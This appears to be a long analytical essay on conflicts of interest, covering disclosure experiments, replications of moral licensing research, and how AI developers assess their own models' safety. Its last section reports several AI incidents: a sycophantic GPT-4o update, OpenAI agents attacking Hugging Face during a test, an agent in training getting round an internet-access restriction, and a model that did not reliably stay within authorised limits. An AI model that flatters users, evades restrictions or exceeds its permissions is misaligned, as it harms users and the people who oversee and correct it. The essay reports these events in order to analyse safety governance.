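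Each additional star in an adviser's rating raised her chance of winning a client by about 32 percentage points. Without disclosure, advisers did not favour jar A. When clients knew about the 50-cent bonus, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Clients did not give significantly lower ratings after disclosure, and they were more likely to pick the jar that paid the adviser at any given difference between the two estimates. This might be another case of people helping an adviser once they know what she wants.

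Deck and Tracy suggest that competition for clients may be a better remedy than disclosure. Their results offer some support, but the study had only 72 participants, and advisers earned more from attracting a client than from steering one. An adviser who stood to earn a large commission might accept a bad rating to get it. Clients also got some feedback on the jar they had turned down, which people who buy a pension or have an operation rarely get about the options they rejected.

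### Why the experiments disagree

Several other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice, including three discussed in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build reputations, and Church and Kuang found that it did so when listeners could punish advisers. Sah (2019) argued that disclosure reduces bias in medicine because medicine has a strong norm of putting patients first.

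Cain and Banker think these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so later feedback often exposed a suggestion outside it as a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice always paid a penalty if the listener asked for one. In some of Sah's experiments, medical advisers knew that another option was clearly better for the patient than the one that paid them, while financial advisers could more easily claim an honest mistake. The difference between the two groups of advisers may therefore have had little to do with professional norms. When Sah's experiments removed this confound, according to Cain and Banker, the results suggested only that medical norms make disclosure better at reducing deliberate lies.

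Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is not a neutral judge of experiments with conflicting results, but his explanation fits some of the other evidence. Nobody in Deck and Tracy's experiment could distinguish a lie from a bad guess about a jar, and disclosure backfired there despite the ratings. It also backfired in Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, where advisers knew the exact number of dots but listeners could not catch them lying. The effect of disclosure may depend on whether the listener can detect a lie, whatever the adviser knows. Ismayilov and Potters' result probably needs a different explanation, such as their advisers' belief that listeners would hardly react.

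Cain and Banker also object that the favourable experiments are about deliberate lying, whereas a conflicted physician usually believes her own advice. But the advisers in the coin and house experiments knowingly exaggerated too, so none of these experiments can show how disclosure affects the advice of an expert whose bias is sincere. She may have no exaggeration to hold back and no guilt for disclosure to relieve, and she might still talk up a treatment to a doubtful patient because she is sure it works.

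### Public registers of payments to doctors

American laws have made drug companies report their payments to doctors, and some have put the records online for anyone to search. A public register doesn't require doctors to tell patients about the payments in person, so it should put less pressure on patients to follow the doctor's advice than a personal disclosure would, but patients have to look up the payments themselves.

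In one of several disclosure studies that Deck and Tracy summarise, Rose and colleagues (2019) found that telling patients about their physicians' financial ties made them more aware of those ties but did not affect their trust or whether they came to their appointments. This resembles the experiments in which listeners responded little to a warning.

Doctors and companies have responded more, though not always as lawmakers might have hoped. Guo and Sriram (2017) found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both brand-name and generic drugs, so the law may have reduced prescribing in general as well as the influence of marketing. Some affected patients may have needed the drugs. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the federal law had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay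 more to fewer doctors.

Chen and colleagues (2019) studied states that publicly posted payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. The fall fits Sah and Loewenstein's suggestion that most doctors would not think a small gift worth any trouble it caused. They also argued that revealing a more tempting gift, such as a free holiday, generally harms a doctor's reputation more, which makes the rise in larger payments harder to explain. Perhaps doctors with large consulting contracts had already decided that the money was worth some criticism.

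Sah and Loewenstein also cite the District of Columbia, where companies had to disclose their spending on drug marketing. That spending, including gifts to physicians, fell between 2007 and 2010. They can't tell whether doctors or companies were responsible for the decline, and the deep recession during that period may have reduced marketing budgets even without the disclosure rule.

### When disclosure is likely to backfire

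In his dissertation, Cain warns against concluding that disclosure is generally counterproductive. He expects it to help people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, more than it helps patients or home buyers. The experiments suggest disclosure is most likely to backfire when the expert can't avoid the conflict, nobody can easily check her advice, and the listener has to respond in front of her. Changing any of these conditions should make disclosure safer. For example, a hospital could have someone other than the doctor explain the doctor's financial interest, then let the patient decide at home.

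The finding that disclosure can backfire has some independent support from Deck and Tracy, but Loewenstein helped run most of the other experiments that showed this, and Ismayilov and Potters found no effect in either direction. Regulators should plan for the possibility that disclosure backfires, but it is a poor reason to keep conflicts secret.

Cain and Banker think disclosure may do the most damage by replacing efforts to remove the conflict. The SEC's 2000 rules on auditors' consulting illustrate the risk because they mostly settled for disclosure.

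## Moral licensing: the claim and its replications

Moral licensing is the claim that people behave less well after behaving well. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested it as one reason advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. If the claim is true, it is a problem for any profession that relies on good conduct to control bias, because an auditor who stands up to one client might go easier on the next. Early studies mostly supported the claim, but many attempts to repeat them have failed.

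### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have two explanations for why a good act might lead to a bad one. Under moral credits, a good deed raises a person's opinion of herself. If it rises above the level she needs to feel comfortable, she can do something wrong and still think well enough of herself. Under moral credentials, the good deed changes how she sees the later act. Someone who has just shown that she isn't sexist can prefer a man for a job and see this as a judgment about the job.

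Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, set out what each version of moral licensing predicts. Moral credentials should help only if the later act is open to interpretation and related to the good one, since opposing sexism doesn't make theft look innocent. Moral credits should work more widely, except where the person would look like a hypocrite, for example by blatantly doing what she had just opposed.

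The distinction between moral credits and moral credentials matters for experts because acting on credits is close to corruption, while relying on credentials is closer to self-serving bias. Suppose an auditor makes a client correct one error and then has to judge a doubtful valuation. If she is acting on moral credits, she approves the valuation knowing that she shouldn't. If she is relying on moral credentials, she sincerely thinks her approval is reasonable because she has proved that she is tough.

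### The founding experiments

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, tested the credentials version on Princeton students. In the first of three experiments, some students judged five statements such as "Most women are not really smart", while others judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most". The "most" statements were easier to reject, and students rejected 4.2 of them on average, compared with 2.5 of the "some" statements. All the students then imagined running a cement company and said whether a job negotiating with builders suited one sex better. Men who had judged the "most" statements favoured a man for the job more than men who had judged the "some" statements, but women's answers hardly differed between the two groups.

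To test whether reading blatantly sexist statements could itself have made the men more sexist, Monin and Miller asked another 39 men only to rate how ambiguous the statements were, which gave them no chance to reject any. The wording made no difference for these men.

In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The applicant with by far the best record was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The students then judged either the cement job or a job in a small-town police force whose officers told racist jokes. On a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 a strong preference for a man (or a white officer), the average was 4.8 among students whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man, and 4.4 among the rest. Choosing the strongest applicant involved little sacrifice, since anyone who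 wanted the best candidate would have done the same.

The third experiment tested whether the students were reassuring themselves or the experimenter. Some students gave their second answer to a new experimenter who did not know about their first choice. They favoured a white officer about as much (4.8) as students who had one experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than students with no credentials (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by protecting a person's self-image, but 30 participants in three groups is very few to support that conclusion.

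Whether the students behaved worse is also debatable. The scenarios gave them respectable reasons to prefer a white man, and Monin and Miller describe the effect as a greater willingness to state an honest opinion, which would often be an improvement in an expert.

### Averaging the studies

Researchers later reported licensing in charitable giving, cheating, environmental behaviour and luxury shopping. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect size of 0.31. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) found almost the same average across 106 effects.

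The studies averaged about 81 participants, too few to measure such an effect well. A comparison of two groups of 40 would detect a true effect of 0.31 only about a quarter of the time, and its result would be statistically significant only if the measured effect exceeded about 0.45. Publication bias could therefore have inflated the average, and Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

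Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They first cleaned the larger dataset, where one effect of about 0.5 had gone in as more than 3, and were left with 76 independent effects that averaged 0.27. They then used two methods of correction. The first fits a line through the results:

measured effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

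The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a study's estimate, and it is larger in small studies. Without publication bias, small studies should usually find the same effect on average as large ones, and *b* should be about zero. If small studies with weak results stay unpublished, the published ones have inflated effects and *b* is positive. The corrected estimate is *a*, the expected effect in a perfectly precise study. The second method assumes that non-significant results have a lower probability of publication, and estimates that probability together with the true average effect.

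The first method gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the second gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott warn that the first figure may be too low and the second too high. If the effect were 0.18, about 57 percent of people who had just behaved well would then behave worse than the average person who hadn't. If licensing did not exist, that figure would be 50 percent.

Neither method can correct for studies that the reviewers never considered. Ferguson and colleagues point out that both reviews included only experiments whose authors had predicted licensing. The reviews left out many similarly designed experiments by researchers who expected good behaviour to lead to more of it.

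### Repeating the experiments

A large new experiment avoids most of these problems, provided that the researchers publish it whatever it finds. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 3,134 participants. It found licensing, but with an effect size of only 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. It did not find the original difference between men and women. *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), a reply from the original researchers' side, objected that the theory had never predicted that difference. The objection seems fair, and the project's overall result is among the best evidence that some licensing exists.

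Another well-known study, by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), reported that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* found no such effect in samples of 105, 150 and 940 people.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment as a registered report, in which reviewers accept the plan before anyone collects data, so the results can't affect whether the study is published. Among 932 Americans recruited online, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08 for the police job. For the cement job, it was between −0.38 and −0.50, meaning that people who had earlier been able to choose a woman favoured men less.

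In *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Chambers (2024) reports that one of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, suggested why the original result might not reappear. Students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing a Black or female applicant despite their race or sex, whereas people today may feel they are choosing the applicant because of it, so the choice might no longer feel like proof of fairness. In the new study, more people did choose the star applicant when that person was a woman or Black than when he was a white man. If this explanation is right, the theory could still hold, but the best-known demonstration of licensing would have depended on the attitudes of a particular time.

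Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from about 110 suitable ones rather than repeating only famous experiments, which may give a misleading picture of a whole field. Twenty-two doctoral students repeated the studies online, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. One of the students' two teachers was Don Moore, who had helped propose licensing as an explanation of the disclosure results. Some studies tested more than one effect, so there were 25 findings to compare.

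| Finding | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good behaviour led to more of it) | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8 percent consists of two findings, one of them only marginally significant. The other, a clear success, concerned people who under-reported their taxable income after earning it through a platform with a social purpose. Under-reporting income is closer to professional misconduct than a preference about an imaginary job is, but this is a single result.

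A non-significant replication doesn't prove that an effect is zero. Sixteen of the 25 findings went in the same direction as the original, though if there were no effect, chance alone would produce at least that many about 11 percent of the time. Donnelly and colleagues accept that licensing may exist but be much weaker than researchers thought. The original studies typically had about a one in nine chance of detecting effects as small as those in the replications.

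### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Their preprint combines data from 115 experiments and 21,770 participants. They preregistered the prediction that licensing would be stronger when someone was watching the participants.

The average licensing effect was 0.65 in experiments with an observer and 0.13 in those without. After a correction for publication bias, these fell to 0.51 and −0.01. The corrected results are moderate evidence that licensing exists with an observer and doesn't exist without one. In each case, the data were about nine times as likely under that conclusion as under its opposite.

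This difference suggests that licensing has more to do with reputation than with private self-image. If a good deed licensed a bad one by improving a person's opinion of herself, it should do so even when she is alone, because she still knows what she has done. When others are watching, she also wants to make a good impression. Once she has made one, she has less reason to behave well and may behave worse. A good deed done without an audience doesn't have this effect, because she wasn't trying to impress anyone.

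A reputational account of moral licensing would also explain why so many online replications failed, since an anonymous participant at home has little reputation to protect. Donnelly and colleagues ran their replications only online, so their results are better evidence against licensing in private than against licensing in front of other people.

Other evidence fits less well. Monin and Miller's students seemed to benefit from credentials that the second experimenter didn't know about, although that experiment was tiny. Ferguson and colleagues describe one study in which licensing occurred only when both acts were public, and another in which it occurred only when the later act was private. Rotella and colleagues also compared different experiments, and those with an observer may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the kind of participant. Only randomly assigning participants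 within one experiment to be observed or not would remove that doubt.

Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on private motives inconclusive, even though their estimate for unobserved people is almost exactly zero. They had predicted weaker licensing when the later act was clearly good or bad, but ambiguity made no difference. This result fits poorly with the credentials version, which requires an act that people can interpret in more than one way.

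### Consistency with past conduct

An older body of research predicts the opposite of licensing. According to self-perception theory, people learn what they are like partly by watching what they do. Someone who gives to charity may conclude that she is a generous person and give again. An auditor who has rejected one client's accounts might come to see herself as strict and find it harder to approve the next doubtful set.

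The best evidence that good behaviour leads to more of it comes from studies of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people agree to a small request before receiving a larger one. In one study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects from experiments that began with good behaviour, regardless of what the researchers had predicted. Good behaviour reliably led to more of it only in foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help or donations, with an effect size of 0.44. Licensing was reliable in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, with an effect size of 0.25, but not in those that measured a failure to do good.

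The licensing result weakens the case for dismissing the claim, because approving false accounts is a bad act, not just a missed chance to do good. But neither version of licensing predicted this pattern. Ferguson and colleagues had expected licensing to be easier when people only failed to do good, because most people find such failures easier to excuse.

Monin and Miller had suggested instead that people stay consistent when refusing a second request would make their first good deed look insincere, but feel free to do something doubtful when the first good deed makes it look innocent. Other researchers have proposed that a good deed leads to consistency when it required a sacrifice, happened long ago or made people think about their values. Donnelly and colleagues consider the conditions for each response poorly understood. In one attempt to confirm that recent good deeds license bad ones,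 people gave more after recalling a good deed.

In a second analysis, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for people who had behaved badly to continue doing so, but these people did tend to compensate with good behaviour when they had the chance. This gives little support to the theory of moral seduction, in which each lenient approval makes the next more likely. The experiments don't test that theory directly, though. An auditor has to defend her past decisions to a client who remembers them, and she can ease her conscience by volunteering at a school without becoming stricter.

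### Licensing among experts

Almost none of this research involves experts making professional judgments, or stakes large enough to affect a career. The participants were mostly students and people recruited online, and they wrote about their good qualities or chose between imaginary applicants. Sah and Loewenstein found that reminding doctors of hardship made gifts seem more acceptable to them, but this is only loosely related to moral licensing, which concerns the effects of good conduct.

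If Rotella and colleagues are right, an expert is most likely to relax her standards in front of people who have seen her behave well. An auditor who has just challenged the managers in front of the company's directors may feel less need to prove her independence at the next meeting. The directors could guard against this by asking for her evidence on each item, however tough she was on the last one. This takes little effort and is sensible even if licensing does not exist.

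The claim that an organisation licenses itself to take risks, for example that an AI developer releases a dangerous model more readily because it has spent a lot on safety research, is a much larger step. In a large company, the people who did the research may not be the people who decide on the release, and the experiments don't show that one group's good conduct licenses another group to take risks. The company also has a financial reason to release the model, which could explain the decision without any licensing. If organisations instead try to stay consistent with their past conduct, a company known for caution would find a risky release harder to justify, both to its own staff and to the public. There is little evidence for either licensing or consistency in organisations.

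The order of events can also mislead. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black applicant, first tried to show that they weren't racist. An organisation might similarly publicise its good works because it already plans to do something controversial. An outsider would see good conduct followed by bad, as licensing predicts, but the good conduct would not have caused the bad.

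## How AI developers judge the safety of their own models

AI developers have more control over how their models' safety is judged than Boeing had with the 737 MAX. Boeing's engineers applied a regulator's rules, but a frontier AI developer largely writes the rules, runs the tests, interprets the results and then decides whether to sell the model.

### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its procedure in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of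 its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

The policy bars outside reviewers from holding a financial interest in Anthropic, but it leaves the decision to two people who work there. The trust can request an outside review, but according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the company's August 2026 risk report.

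Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this process may change. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has internal councils approve the company's response when a model nears a danger threshold.

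OpenAI and Anthropic pay employees partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. By September 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. The Business Times reported that OpenAI was also heading for a stock market listing, which would make the shares easier to sell. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price also depends on advertising and many other things, so a single model probably affects its employees' wealth less.

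A developer that delays a release can also lose its lead. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that even Anthropic now releases a model every month or two and gives outside testers only days. If a better model will follow in eight weeks, four more weeks of testing could halve the time that the current one is the company's best product.

An employee who owns no shares may still lean towards her employer, as Moore and colleagues' flat-fee agents did towards their clients.

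### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's policy at the time included a capability threshold for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worried that a model this good at AI research might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks in time.

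Anthropic had built automated tests for this threshold, and a model that failed them clearly hadn't crossed it. But Opus 4.6 passed most of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). One test was to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with experimental software tools and 190 times faster with the standard ones. On a set of research tasks, it scored 0.61. Anthropic would have confidently ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold if it had scored below 0.60.

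Passing these tests did not mean the model could do a researcher's job, because they were mostly short tasks with clear scores, while a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks and work with other people. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether better tools and supporting software could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

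Anthropic contacted the five people whose answers implied higher risk. It had some reason to, because several had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more doubtful on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher on those terms.

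The company was open about how weak its case was. It published the original answers, called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that models would probably cross the threshold in the near future. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the company's reliance on the survey, though he thought other developers' systems were worse.

The survey mattered again in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, also dated February 2026. Anthropic concluded there that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

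### What METR found wrong with the survey

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but it still wrote in its report that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, then dropped the objection in an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

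The answer options caused a larger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could soon replace a researcher, they would all have chosen that option and the survey would have looked unanimous, even though a 40 percent chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

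METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. In the survey's title, the company named the safety level it was trying to rule out, and in the opening it told employees that their answers would be a main input into that decision. The most important question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated the wording a minor issue and did not think it wrong to tell people the survey's purpose.

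It gave the same rating to the selective follow-up, an example of unwelcome evidence getting extra scrutiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 16 employees think replacement is unlikely and 6 think it likely, but two people on each side misread the question and choose the wrong answer. The mistakes cancel out, so the totals are still 10 and 6. If the company then questions only the people who chose "likely", it will correct two mistakes and leave the other two, and the totals will become 12 and 4, even if nobody puts pressure on the employees. Employees may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it saw only summaries of the questions and answers.

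Sixteen answers are also few. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had clearly said no, a sizeable minority of its staff might have said yes. Let *p* be the share of all technical staff who would say yes. The chance that 16 people picked at random all say no is

(1 − *p*)¹⁶

which falls to 5 percent only when *p* reaches about 0.17. The survey could therefore easily have missed a view held by one employee in ten.

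METR also doubted that employees could judge the model accurately, especially if they had not used it much. Its doubts came partly from its own trial, published in July 2025, in which experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when they had worked 19 percent slower. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, they would have overrated Opus 4.6 and the survey would have exaggerated the danger, whereas a conflict of interest would be expected to make them understate it.

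Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument because, as METR pointed out, AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing anyone. For example, it could run and analyse every experiment while humans chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on how employees used the model, which helped, but METR relied substantially on evidence from outside the company. It had its own test results, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had largely automated any dangerous field of research. Little of this evidence existed when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its main evidence was too weak to support it.

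The survey mattered less at the time of release than this might suggest. If a model crossed the threshold, the old policy required a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing its own goals. In its *System Card* (2025) for the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such arguments for all clearly more capable frontier models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. A "yes" would therefore have created little extra work, though it might still have been embarrassing. The promise was a sensible way to deal with a conflict of interest, because it left the company with less to lose by judging a close call correctly. But the Risk Report then used the same survey as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research, and the case for very low risk depended on that conclusion.

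### Unclear evidence and unwelcome results

If conflicts of interest affect AI developers as they affect other professionals, we should expect developers to be most biased where the evidence is unclear, and to scrutinize unwelcome results more than welcome ones. We should also expect them to relax their criteria as a decision gets closer, and their staff to sincerely feel impartial throughout. The Opus 4.6 survey fits the first two predictions fairly well, but it is only one case.

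In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

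OpenAI could easily justify giving more weight to favourable numbers than to a vague feeling that something was wrong. A company with no stake might have done the same, since measurements are usually better than hunches. But users' approval wasn't a neutral measure of safety, because people may like being flattered and a product they like makes money.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to reconcile with a simple story of commercial bias:

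- In early August, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework, and paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported.
- Later that month, after its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training of new models, according to Axios.
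- In September, an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported.
- It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

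Two of these pauses followed events that left little room for interpretation. When an agent has attacked another company, a developer that wants to carry on will struggle to find an innocent explanation. This fits the prediction that bias is weaker when the facts are clear. The first pause fits it poorly, because OpenAI was unsure how dangerous Astra was and still chose caution. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence against a strong bias, because the failures came from the company's own tests and it could have disputed what they meant. By then, though, the earlier incidents had probably made another failure much more damaging to the company.

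It is easy to attribute too much to incentives. Someone who knows what a company decided can call the evidence clear if it stopped and unclear if it went ahead. A fair test would have people who don't know the outcome rate how clear the evidence was for many release decisions. The public record is also a poor sample, because outsiders are more likely to hear about a bad release than about a doubtful model that staff quietly improved.

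Some of Anthropic's practices also run counter to the prediction about scrutiny. When it tests for dangerous abilities, it counts the highest score any version of the model achieved during training, which makes an alarming result harder to dismiss as a fluke. After publishing Opus 4.6's results on ordinary ability tests, it also rechecked some of the good ones, found a few more cases of cheating or unintended solutions, and lowered the scores. The reductions were tiny (one score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent), so admitting them did the company almost no harm.

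In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had used those platforms for some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue harmful goals of their own, from "very low" to "low". A company that wanted only reassuring answers would have avoided both disclosures. The gap may have gone unnoticed for eleven months through ordinary oversight, but people are also less likely to check safeguards they want to believe are working.

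Developers now use their own models to help test those models' safety. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug tests of Opus 4.6 and analyse the results. This could add another bias if training has made a model lenient towards itself or its developer, though Anthropic did not think it posed a significant risk in this case.

### When the criteria change

Anthropic changed one of its criteria for biological weapons risk between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the test, PhD scientists used the model to help write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures indicate a more dangerous model. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8, explaining that further analysis and expert advice suggested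 the new figure better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work.

Lowering the limit from 4.5 failures to 1.8 did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6. But users of Opus 4.5, who had four days for the task instead of three, had averaged 5.6. That was only 1.1 above the old limit but would have been 3.8 above the new one. The new limit may well be more accurate, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had chosen it before a model came close to the old one.

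Anthropic also changed who took the staff survey. For Opus 4.5, it surveyed 18 of the employees who used the model most for programming, and none thought the model could replace a researcher. For Opus 4.6, it included people from a wider range of jobs. The company explained that heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people with less experience of a model may judge it less well. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than earlier groups, so the change probably made the model look less capable. Anthropic also did not decide in advance how many employees would have to say yes for it to treat the threshold as crossed.

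The threshold for automating AI research has changed twice since Opus 4.6.

| Policy | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Before February 24, 2026 | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, with a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year |
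| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research |

Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold in the same month that it said it could barely rule out that a model had reached it. This looks like the softening that conflict-of-interest research predicts, though Anthropic kept the main duty attached to the threshold. It still assesses the risk that its models will sabotage its work, now under a separate heading.

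The July definition explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold improvement. Two such years of progress in one would be

9 × 9 = 81

so an 81-fold improvement would count as double the normal rate, not an 18-fold one. The arithmetic is precise, but the company still has to decide what rate it would have expected without AI's help, and whether a faster rate came from AI or from extra staff and hardware. An employee who wants to avoid crossing the threshold could sincerely argue either point. Crossing it would also have consequences, because Anthropic would then have to get an outside review of any risk report that it published with important parts removed.

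Other changes made the rules stricter, or stricter in one way and more lenient in another. In February, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons concerned disasters far worse than COVID-19. By July, it was stricter in that it included disasters only as bad as COVID-19. But it also looks more lenient, because a model now has to substitute for a rare specialist, whereas before it only had to help a capable team significantly. If the revisions came only from honest learning, we would expect some to tighten the rules and some to loosen them. We can't tell from a few examples at one company whether the loosening ones are more common than they should be.

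### Dropping the promise to pause

The most important change in February was to Anthropic's promise about pausing. Its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did, and to pausing if it couldn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that a careful developer that paused alone might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

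Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had earlier reported that the company dropped a 2023 promise to define detailed warning-sign tests for its next safety level before training certain models. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for changing its policy and was rigorous about it.

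The argument for dropping the promise to pause is reasonable, since the benefit of one developer pausing depends on how the others would respond, which nobody knows. But it is also the argument that would most appeal to a company that wanted to keep selling models, because it presents the company's competitive position, which gives it an interest in continuing, as a reason to continue. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts this kind of justification, one that could persuade a neutral observer. The argument could still be right, and an unbiased company might have reached the same conclusion.

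Anthropic claims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the change, that its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. If so, one developer's promise can influence its competitors, which weakens the case for giving up promises that apply regardless of what competitors do. However, pausing is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a policy, so competitors that copied the policy might not copy a pause.

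The timing fits the prediction that people loosen their criteria as a decision nears. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are far from dangerous, and Anthropic gave up its promise when it expected its next models to cross a threshold. But an unbiased company would also examine such a promise most carefully at that point.

### Do staff feel impartial?

No published study seems to have asked safety staff at AI companies how much their employer's interests affect their judgment, so the fourth prediction is almost untested. The public documents are more candid than that prediction might suggest. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In the Opus 4.6 system card, it warns that short deadlines may lead teams to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

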